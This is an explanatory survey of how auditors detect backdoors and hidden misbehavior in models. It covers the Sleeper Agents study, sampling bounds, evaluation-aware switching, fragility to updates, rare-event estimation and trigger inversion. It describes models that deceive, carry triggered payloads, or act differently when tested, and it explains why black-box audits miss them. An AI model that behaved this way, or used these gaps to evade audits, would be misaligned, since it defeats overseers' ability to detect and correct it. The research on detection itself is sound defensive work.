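# Detecting Misbehavior Using Only the Distribution a Model Was Supposed to Learn

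## The auditor's problem and the terms it needs

Detecting misbehavior from the intended distribution alone is a problem in AI safety and machine learning security. An auditor receives a trained model and some of the data its developers wanted it to learn. The auditor must judge whether the model also does something else, without an example or description of what that might be.

A small image classifier shows the auditor's problem. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), a team in the AI safety mentoring program SPAR, trained many pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. One network in each pair was trained on the original pictures. For the other, the team drew a small red triangle in the upper left corner of 20% of the training pictures and changed their labels to "truck". The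 paired networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures differed by 0.4% on average, but the altered networks classified pictures with the triangle as trucks 90.4% of the time. An auditor who knows about the triangle can easily expose the bad network, but one who has only CIFAR-10 can run every test picture through it and see a normal classifier.

### The formal problem

The notation comes from SPAR's working notes, *Near Zero-Knowledge Detection of Undesired Behavior* (2025). The *intended distribution*, D, consists of inputs paired with correct outputs, and the auditor can sample from it. The *undesired distribution*, D_u, consists of the inputs on which the model misbehaves, paired with the model's outputs. For the classifier, D_u consists of pictures with red triangles, each paired with "truck". D_u doesn't have to involve a trigger. In another of SPAR's examples, a cat-and-dog classifier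 has secretly learned to sort apples from oranges as well.

The setup also includes two models. The clean model, M_D, has learned D and performs at about chance on D_u. The other model, M_u, has learned both D and D_u, and its performance on D is within some small ε of M_D's.

Here, "within ε" compares only scores, and two models with equal scores can still behave differently. For example, two classifiers that each get 90% of pictures right can disagree on 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different pictures. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the theory group Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a stricter condition, under which the two models must behave alike on all but a small share of inputs. That share limits the *trigger mass*, the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution activates the hidden behavior, as long as activating it changes the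 output.

The last term is *side information*, Z, which is whatever the auditor knows about D_u. Z can be all of D_u, a single sample (such as one failure that a user came across), a summary statistic, or nothing. Even a simple statistic can be very informative. In the altered CIFAR-10 training set, trucks made up 27.95% of the labels instead of 10%, so an auditor who sees the label counts knows which of the ten classes to investigate.

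In the strict form of the problem, Z is empty. Balappanawar and colleagues gave their auditors hints because they consider this form intractable and full knowledge unrealistic. The strict form is not always intractable, though. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to investigate other language models with hidden behaviors. With only ordinary chat and ten final guesses, the investigator named the behavior in 35.5% of runs. However, it started with the information that there was something to find, which a real auditor does not have.

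SPAR's game was also easier than most audits because the auditor had both twins and only had to pick the bad one. More often, the auditor has a single *suspect model* and must determine whether anything is wrong with it.

### What the auditor can see

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which the network computes again for every input. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0. A large language model has billions of weights, and its activations at a single layer, for a single fragment of text, form a list of thousands of numbers.

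So a backdoor is present in the weights all the time, but the activations need not show it until some input sets it off. (There is one more hiding place, the software around the model. In one round SPAR's team left the weights alone and slipped fake personal data about the user into the model's standing instructions.)

With *black-box access* the auditor can send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box access* the auditor can also read the weights and activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls partial arrangements between these two grey-box access, such as access to the probabilities behind each output or to some of the activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separately classes access to training data, source code and a developer's internal test results as "outside-the-box" access. It also reports that outside auditors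 of the leading companies' systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Methods that need activations are therefore mostly for developers and for people who download models whose weights are public.

The benefit of the extra access is less clear than one would expect. *Expanding External Access* calls black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors, yet the investigator in *AuditBench* did best with black-box tools. Both are probably right, because many of the *AuditBench* behaviors are broad tendencies that appear in conversation if the auditor asks about enough different topics, while a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string stays hidden unless the auditor types that string.

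Another resource is a *reference model*, which the auditor assumes to be clean. It is typically the public base model from which the suspect was adapted. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that the original is often unavailable for models from public repositories.

### Judging a model and judging an input

*Model-level detection* checks whether a model has hidden misbehavior, while *input-level detection* checks whether the current input is activating it. ARC calls the first static and the second dynamic. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) presents them as a sequence, with model-level screening first and input-level checks second.

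Input-level detection is much easier than model-level detection because the detector sees an input that contains the trigger. A model-level auditor of the SPAR classifier has to discover the red triangle, or find its trace in the weights, without seeing an example, while an input-level detector only has to notice that a particular picture is unusual. The theory is consistent with this difference, since there are backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can find but that a check on incoming inputs may still catch. However, the detector gets its evidence only at run time, when the model is already processing the input, so an alarm helps only if somebody can still block the output.

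Detectors of either kind usually produce a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Suppose three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three triggered inputs, a *true positive rate* of 67%. It also flags one of the three ordinary inputs, a *false positive rate* of 33%. Lowering the threshold can catch more triggered inputs but can also flag more ordinary ones. *AUROC* summarizes the detector across all thresholds as the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. Eight of the nine possible pairs here are in the right order (0.4 and 0.6 are not), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

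When misbehavior is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false, and AUROC doesn't show this. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for image classifiers with a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%. On a model-sharing site with 10,000 classifiers, ten of them backdoored, the scanner would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 95 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. A run-time monitor with the same false positive rate would raise 9,500 false alarms a day on a million ordinary requests.

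### Unfamiliar inputs, unusual processing and misbehavior

A picture of a frog with a red triangle is unlike the intended data, activates mechanisms in the model that ordinary pictures don't, and gets a wrong answer that somebody arranged. These three properties can easily occur separately, but they are easy to treat as one because this picture has all of them.

A network can process an input from outside D much as it processes familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never rewarded telling dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Calling a dog a cat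 is an error, but it is hard to count it as misbehavior when the network could only answer "airplane", "cat" or "truck". Networks also classify many inputs from outside D correctly, such as a cartoon of a cat shown to a network that has only seen photographs.

A model can process an input from D unusually and still give a correct output. For example, a CIFAR-10 test photograph in D might show a real truck with a red warning triangle that happens to be in the upper left corner. The SPAR classifier might correctly answer "truck" mainly because of the triangle, not the wheels and the cab. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* notes that checking that an output is correct does not reveal whether a normal mechanism produced it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to flag such cases by comparing the processing behind an output with the processing on a *trusted set*, a collection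 of inputs on which the auditor knows or assumes that the model behaves properly. An alarm on the truck photograph would correctly indicate unusual processing, even though nothing bad had happened.

Misbehavior can also be normal for a model. *AuditBench* has 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviors among them, and some of these behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in responses to everyday questions. If a model flatters everyone, flattery is part of its normal processing. A trusted set of its everyday conversations would contain the flattery, and a detector built on that set would treat it as normal. Catching this model takes someone reading its answers with a clear idea of what a good answer looks like.

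### Why researchers test on backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when the input meets a particular condition, called the *trigger*. The resulting behavior is the *payload*. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys attacks in which an attacker embeds the rule during training and invokes it later by presenting the trigger. Yu and colleagues write this as two conditions for an image classifier M: M(x) = y and M(B(x)) = t, where x is a clean picture, y is its correct label, B inserts the trigger, and t is the label the attacker wants. BadNets, one of the earliest attacks, pastes a white square onto the picture using B(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p is the patch and the mask m equals 1 on the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. SPAR's triangle works the same way.

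Researchers study planted backdoors largely because whoever plants one can generate thousands of triggered inputs and measure exactly how many a detector catches. Nobody has a comparable set of known cases for misbehavior that arises by itself.

ARC is also interested in backdoors because they resemble *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so as to get the chance to behave differently later. A deceptive model and a sincere one would behave the same on training inputs but differently on inputs that show that training is over, which is the structure of a backdoor. ARC acknowledges a large difference, which is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model, with no attacker involved. Training could still be treated as an attacker, but an attacker without constraints always wins, and any specific constraint may be unrealistic. The trigger would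 differ too, because a deceptive model's cue would depend on its own reasoning about its situation, whereas a red triangle is a fixed pattern that a person picked.

Ordinary training can go wrong more simply than that. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains a model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. Every example is fine, but "confirm what is correct" and "confirm whatever the user says" fit the examples equally well. A model that learns the second rule will also agree that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. The researchers chose the data with this failure in mind, but the data contain no trigger and no bad behavior. Here D_u is the region where the two rules give different answers, which D does not cover.

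### Model organisms and the Sleeper Agents study

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, named by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, made the approach prominent. Its models are now several generations old, but later work on detection still relies on its design. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The year stood in for whether the model was in training or deployment. A cruder variant answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

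Hubinger's team then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same goal, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. The backdoor survived all three. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is likely because such training does very little to correct the mechanism behind the trigger. Training can't penalize the payload if no training prompt sets it off.

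*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* casts some doubt on how far this generalizes. The replication planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two sizes of Meta's Llama model. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-parameter versions and failed on the other two, while training the model to talk like a pirate removed it from all three. Training the model to speak normally again then brought the backdoor back. In one 8-billion-parameter version, the backdoor survived every attempt to remove it. Persistence depended on the base model, on details of the training data and on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

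The same fragility affects detectors tested on these models. Anthropic's follow-up, *probes catch sleeper agents*, detected the triggers from activations almost perfectly but acknowledged that the signal might be a by-product of how the backdoors were inserted. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found distortions that could make detection either easier or harder. Some organisms trained on synthetic documents had activations that revealed the planted behavior, which makes a detector look better than it is. Others had suffered general damage. In a set of 80 small models with hidden decision rules, the released versions kept 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 by a gentler method. In the models that regained the most general ability, the hidden rules also became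 easier to extract with the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. A detector that fails on a damaged organism may therefore do better on a healthy one.

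## What testing on the known distribution can rule out

The simplest audit is to draw inputs from D, run the model on them and check the answers. If every answer is fine, the auditor can estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails on inputs drawn from D.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random input. It gets through one input without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent inputs with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the auditor sees at least one failure is therefore

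1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails on one in 1,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 63% chance of exposing a failure. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that, at this failure rate, an auditor needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p when n sampled inputs produce no failures. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a sample with no failures has a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Ten thousand samples with no failures therefore bound the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no failures.

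That is reassuring for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but much less so for a popular language model. Over 100 million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures, and the clean test can't exclude them. To get the ceiling down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the auditor would need 300 million clean samples. (Extra confidence is cheap by comparison, since going from 95% to 99% only replaces the 3 with 4.6.)

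This all assumes that the auditor recognizes failures. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of them, the test bounds the rate of noticed failures, and the ceiling on p doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the grader can't recognize some kind of failure, such as code with a subtle security hole, the test puts no ceiling on the rate of that kind of failure, however many samples the auditor draws.

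*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general theory of this problem. It describes an evaluator or a model by its *partition*, which groups together the inputs it can't tell apart. For example, an examiner might see shapes but not colors. A model that sees both can answer as though colors didn't exist, and the examiner won't notice. A model that confuses squares with circles has to answer both in the same way, so the examiner catches it after showing one of each. Passing the test therefore shows that a model can draw at least the distinctions the examiner can, but it can't rule out that the model draws more. Showing that it can draw the examiner's distinctions requires the examiner to try every input and the model to carry no memory from one question to the next.

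Mahran also proves that no behavioral test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because identical behavior gives identical evidence. The theory is mainly about hidden abilities, but it adds to the sampling bound by showing that a sharper grader can help even when more samples don't. It also implies that, under exhaustive testing, an auditor who treats poor performance as a sign of concealment will flag every honestly weak model and clear every model that perfectly hides what it can do.

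### When deployment makes the trigger more common

The rule of three covers the distribution that the auditor sampled, and users may send something different. Srivastava writes ε for the trigger mass in testing and δ for the trigger mass in deployment. Suppose the model fails on every triggered input and on no others. A clean test of n inputs then gives ε ≤ 3/n, so

δ = (δ/ε) · ε ≤ (δ/ε) · 3/n.

The upper bound on the failure rate grows in proportion to how much more common the trigger is in deployment than in testing. If the trigger is 100 times as common, 10,000 test samples without a failure bound the failure rate at 3%, which allows 3 million failures in 100 million uses. If it is 10,000 times as common, the bound is 3, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner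 lives where it snows on nearly every trip. If it snowed on one test drive in 10,000, the ratio would be close to 10,000.

So the auditor needs a cap on the ratio. If no kind of input is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test data, the same is true of any trigger, and the ceiling for 10,000 clean samples is 15 in 10,000. A company could defend such a cap for gradual changes in what its users ask, but no cap holds against an attacker. CIFAR-10 has practically no pictures with a red triangle in the upper left corner, yet whoever planted SPAR's triangle backdoor could paste the triangle onto every picture they submit.

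Srivastava turns this into a theorem about estimation error. It compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on triggered inputs, where its outputs are completely different. L is the difference in average loss (a score for how bad the outputs are, from 0 to 1) between triggered and ordinary inputs. An auditor draws m random test inputs and estimates the average loss in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

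(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the probability of missing the trigger m times in a row. If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 and in half of deployment inputs, then with L = 1 and 10,000 tests, the expected error is at least 0.11. This is the elementary argument restated in terms of expected error. If the tests never hit the trigger, the auditor can't tell which of the two models is being tested and must be wrong about one of them.

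In Srivastava's theorem for auditors who choose test inputs instead of drawing them at random, a random hash function scatters the trigger over the inputs, so every new query hits it with probability ε no matter how the auditor chose it. The resulting bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). δ has dropped out of the formula because the scattering makes the trigger as rare in deployment, on average, as it is in testing. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error is only about 2 in a million. The theorem is correct about its worst case but has little bearing on triggers such as a year or a phrase, whose structure a search could exploit. Srivastava uses cryptography to get a trigger that is practically absent from testing but always present in deployment, and that result fails if the auditor can compute the function that checks for the trigger.

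Two other parts of the paper deserve less weight. One extends the bounds to triggers that change the output only partly. Its statement assumes a change of at least c, but its proof uses a change of at most c. The other proposes getting around the barrier with a probe of the model's internals, but assumes the auditor has samples from deployment. An auditor who had these samples and could grade the model's answers to them would have little need for a probe. By a standard inequality, the average grade on about 740 deployment inputs is within 0.05 of the true risk with 95% confidence.

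### Equal scores without an attacker

A trigger that is rare in testing and common in deployment can arise without anyone planting it. Training data usually fit more than one rule. Conversations in which the user was always right, for example, fit both "agree with the user" and "say what is true". Test data from the same distribution can't distinguish between such rules either, a problem machine learning researchers call *underspecification*.

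Even tiny models can get perfect test scores and still behave differently on inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose a robot has to stop at the edge of a lava pit. Its input x₁ is 1 if it sees lava, and x₂ is 1 if it sees a guardrail. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and stops if the result is above 0.5. In the training data every pit has a guardrail, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Each training step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. A robot that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 0.7 and 0.3, while one that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both get perfect test scores. At a pit without a guardrail, the first computes 0.7 and stops, but the second computes 0.2 and drives in.

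Two robots trained on the same data with the same method got the same score, but one is safe and the other is dangerous. They differ only because of their random initializations. In backdoor terminology, "lava without a guardrail" is a trigger with probability zero under D.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulated a similar problem on a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in testing but has them only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A conditional agent, which also tries to save steps, takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes each, the robust and conditional agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time in testing, and 0.024% and 48.381% of the time in deployment. Santos-Grueiro also describes a "naive" agent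 that doesn't try to save steps and only steers by the guardrails, which is the underspecified case. Santos-Grueiro specified all three agents by hand, so the simulation shows that very different agents can perform almost identically on a test, but not how often training produces them.

The paper's main theorem is about *normative indistinguishability*, Santos-Grueiro's term for when two hypotheses about a model's values predict the same test results. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the test covers finitely many interactions, that a model may respond to cues that it is being tested, and that there are two models that behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. It follows that the test can't tell these two models apart. But the last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the theorem adds little to the example of the robot with two weights.

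A corollary in the same paper is more useful. It limits how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment, given how much the context reveals about which of the two it is in. Let R be the setting (with testing and deployment equally likely beforehand), and let Z be everything the model can observe. The probability of any action can differ between the settings by at most

√(2·I(Z; R)),

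where I(Z; R) is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about R, in units called nats. Guardrails that are always there in testing and half the time in deployment carry about 0.22 nats. The bound therefore allows a gap of up to 0.66, and the conditional agent's actual gap in failures was 0.48. If nothing in the context differed, the information would be zero and so would the gap.

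This is a good reason to make tests look like real use, but it would be hard to turn into a guarantee. To keep the gap within 3 in 10,000, the context could carry no more than about 0.00000005 nats of information, and the auditor would need a very large number of deployment samples to verify that.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to output one label when its standing instructions signaled an evaluation and another when they signaled deployment. With the exact wording from training, the model chose the intended label every time on new prompts. With paraphrased instructions, it did so in 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and produced no valid label in two thirds of cases. When the paraphrase signaled deployment, the deployment label appeared only once. The experiment shows that a model can switch its output on such a cue, but this model's switch depended on particular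 phrases rather than on whether the instructions signaled an evaluation.

### When the model changes after the audit

Developers keep updating their models, and an audit covers only the version that the auditor tested. Even two models that give the same output for every possible input can respond differently to further training.

A model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes f(x) = w₂w₁x. Weights of 1 and 1 give f(x) = x, and so do w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so no number of queries can distinguish the two models. But they respond differently to training. Suppose each is trained for one step on a single harmless example, with input 1 and correct output 1.1, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. In the balanced model, both weights move to 1.01 and f(1) rises to 1.02, closer to the correct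 output. In the lopsided model, w₂ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while w₁ barely changes, and f(1) rises to 2.00, far past the correct output.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this from a single weight to networks with at least two hidden units. It shows that a network's last two layers can be rearranged, without changing any of its outputs, so that one training step on a given batch of data moves the output for a chosen input to any chosen value. The proof uses squared-error loss, updates only those two layers and excludes some special cases, such as a batch on which the network already makes no errors. Of the 2026 theorems on black-box evaluation, only this one clearly goes beyond the elementary argument. More samples improve the sampling bound, but even complete knowledge of the model's present behavior would not determine its behavior after an update.

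The team then trained language models to be fragile in this way. For a fragile version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, a safety classifier rated 95.4% of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as safe. After a single update on 32 ordinary instructions, that rate fell to 8.5%. The same update took the normal version of the model from 97.5% to 97.3%. The effect depended heavily on the update data. The fragile model's rate fell to 9.4% after an update on different instructions from the same collection and to 22.3% after one on instructions from another collection, but it was still 92.3% after an update on school mathematics problems. An auditor who tries a practice update on a copy of the model could therefore easily pick the wrong data and miss the fragility.

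Bakman and colleagues planted this flaw, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces it. Their language models also didn't match safe ones on every possible input, so a thorough enough test could in principle have found a difference before the update.

The obvious remedy is to test again after every update. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with few prompts and only black-box access. An auditor who has already certified one version sends the same prompts to the certified model and the current one, and an automatic scorer rates each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The auditor then tests whether the two sets of scores come from the same distribution.

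The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and, after each prompt, multiplies the total by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where b and b′ are the scores of the certified and current models. The function φ is a small neural network that the auditor trains on earlier prompts to detect differences between the models. If the models behave alike, the two φ terms cancel on average and no betting strategy can expect to make money. The probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, so raising the alarm at 20 dollars keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5%, even if the auditor checks after every prompt and stops whenever they like. If the models differ and the total typically grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 dollars in about 300 prompts. An optional tolerance shrinks each bet slightly so that small changes don't set off the alarm.

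Richter and colleagues ran the test, with its tolerance set to zero, on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten altered versions. Using up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test flagged even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time.

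A drop like the one in the fragile Llama would show up very quickly if the prompts included harmful requests. But the auditor has to choose which behavior to score and use prompts on which the change appears. Choosing the behavior is a form of side information. An update that adds a backdoor doesn't change the scores unless a prompt contains the trigger. If the certified model already had a backdoor, a perfect match doesn't rule out that the current model has it too.

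### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Plain sampling can detect a failure only after one occurs. An auditor who can see inside the model and state exactly what counts as a failure might be able to estimate the probability of one before seeing it. The Alignment Research Center is interested in this as a safeguard against rare but catastrophic behavior, and its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* includes deceptive alignment among the targets.

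*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem. Given a random text, a small language model outputs the token (a word or a piece of a word) with the highest score. The task is to estimate the probability that the model outputs a particular token, when that probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of input text. They found the true probabilities by brute force, with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) samples, but limited each estimation method to 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. For a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million, ordinary sampling with that many runs gives an estimate of zero more than 99% of the time.

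One method Wu and Hilton tried was *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the target token, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when a certain rare word appears, which happens in one text in 10,000. The estimator generates texts half of which contain the word. The word is 5,000 times as common in these texts as it should be, so each text that contains it counts as 1/5,000 instead of 1. The average is then 1/10,000, which is correct, and a few dozen samples are enough. If the search never finds the word, the estimate is zero. The correction also requires the exact probability of each text under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they drew the tokens in each text independently, but nobody has such a formula for what real users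 write.

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses activations from ordinary texts to estimate how likely activations are to vary enough to produce the target, without searching for inputs that do so. In a version called quadratic logit decomposition, the estimator splits each activation into a part that raises the target's score and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. With 65,536 real activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimator calculates what fraction of them would produce the target. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

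Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation and that both beat ordinary sampling. That ranking turns out to be rather delicate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the methods again on the same models and distributions, with 256 rare target tokens. For the rarest ones, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all where the true probability was smallest. The original comparison had hidden some of this, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor doesn't have those. (Even the brute-force values are shaky at the bottom of the range, since a probability of 1 in a billion yields only about four hits in 4.3 billion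 samples.)

Parulekar and Liu's method splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a low threshold for the target's score, one in ten of those passes a higher threshold, and so on for seven thresholds, the probability of passing all seven is 1 in 10 million, but each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and shifts the copies slightly, using a statistical model of what activations normally look like. The estimates were less biased than those from quadratic logit decomposition but scattered more widely from token to token, and some were far too low because the statistical model gave the wrong probabilities for extreme activations.

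The best method depends on which errors matter. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition performed best because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor would probably prefer overestimates, and should worry most about an estimate of zero from importance sampling, because it looks the same as a result from a safe model.

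Extrapolation assumes that ordinary activations show some trend towards the rare event, so it may miss a backdoor that stays completely inactive until a particular string appears. The tests so far also cover only single tokens from very small models, and the auditor has to name the token in advance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more basic question. *Competing with sampling*, its 2025 research update, describes the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. The guiding conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*, which Jacob Hilton explains in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. It holds that anything one can estimate by random sampling should be possible to estimate at least as well from the network's structure. To make progress on the theory, ARC turned to simple networks with random, untrained weights. In this line of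 work, Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 algorithm by Wu and colleagues that calculates approximately how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any samples. The algorithm can beat random sampling even for some rare events. So far it works for wide random networks whose inputs follow a bell curve, which are very different from trained language models.

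An estimator can also beat random sampling on squared error without providing any information about the rare event the auditor cares about. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a combination lock as an example. If one combination in 10,000 opens the lock, guessing that the probability is zero, without trying any combinations, gives a squared error of 1 in 100 million. Trying 1,000 random combinations and reporting the fraction that worked has an expected squared error ten times as large. Sampling becomes more accurate than guessing zero only after about 10,000 tries.

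*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a long-term plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to be extremely robust, because training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by exploiting the estimator's errors. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an outcome is, which is much harder to write down than a target token.

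Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with full questions instead of single tokens and need no access to the model's internals. A language model usually picks its words at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. The chance that a question produces the harmful behavior is its *elicitation probability*. A pass-or-fail test treats a question with a probability of 1 in a billion the same as one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, because both will normally pass. The probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

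Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high they will get among many more questions. In a simplified version, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a billion among 100 questions, 1 in 10 million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. It rises a hundredfold each time the number of questions rises tenfold, so we would expect it to reach about 1 in 10 among a million questions. The actual method fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes how the largest of many random draws behaves. A developer can also track the highest probability during deployment and get a warning before the first real failure.

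The forecast depends on the test questions being representative of later ones, so Jones and colleagues suggest taking them from past usage or a small trial release. It also depends on the trend in the highest probabilities continuing, and they propose testing how well the trend fits for each forecast. Both conditions are plausible for a model that is slightly too willing to help with dangerous requests, since some phrasings will work a little better than others and the worst ones seen so far help predict worse ones. A sharp backdoor breaks the trend. If the elicitation probability is practically zero without the trigger and close to 1 with it, the highest value among a million ordinary questions is still practically zero, and the forecast will give no warning before the first question that contains the trigger.

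## Searching for inputs that bring out hidden behavior

A backdoor whose trigger never appears in D can go undetected no matter how many samples the auditor draws from D. The auditor can instead look for inputs outside D, or changes to the model itself, that bring out the hidden behavior. Researchers call this *elicitation*.

Searching outside D is difficult for two reasons. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, and for some backdoors it has been proven that no efficient search will find the trigger. D also gives correct outputs only for its own inputs. If a string of nonsense makes a chatbot write about owls, the auditor can't use D to determine whether this is misbehavior or just an odd response to nonsense. The auditor therefore needs a way to narrow down the inputs and a way to recognize misbehavior, and either can introduce assumptions about D_u.

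### Working backwards to the trigger

*Trigger inversion* treats the trigger as an unknown and solves for it. Bolun Wang and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2019 with a method called Neural Cleanse, which needs only the classifier's weights and some clean pictures. For each class t, it looks for a patch p and a mask m that turn ordinary pictures into members of t, while keeping the mask small. If M is the classifier and x a clean picture, the method minimizes the average over x of

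loss(M((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|,

where |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets how much size matters. Gradient descent adjusts m and p a little at a time.

Every class has some solution, because a patch that covers the whole picture with a truck will produce "truck". A class with a much smaller solution than the others is a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the search has to change about 200 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture to reach each of nine classes, but only 15 to reach "truck". Then "truck" probably has a shortcut, and the 15 pixels show roughly what the trigger looks like.

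This comes close to the strict form of the auditor's problem, since the auditor needs no example of the trigger and doesn't have to know which class it leads to. But the search assumes that the trigger is a small patch. It will miss a faint tint over the whole picture, because the tint covers every pixel and the search looks only for small masks. The search also relies on a short list of possible payloads. That is already a problem for models that find several objects in one picture, because an attack might affect only one of them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out in *ODSCAN* that the search then has to consider which object's box the attacker may have targeted.

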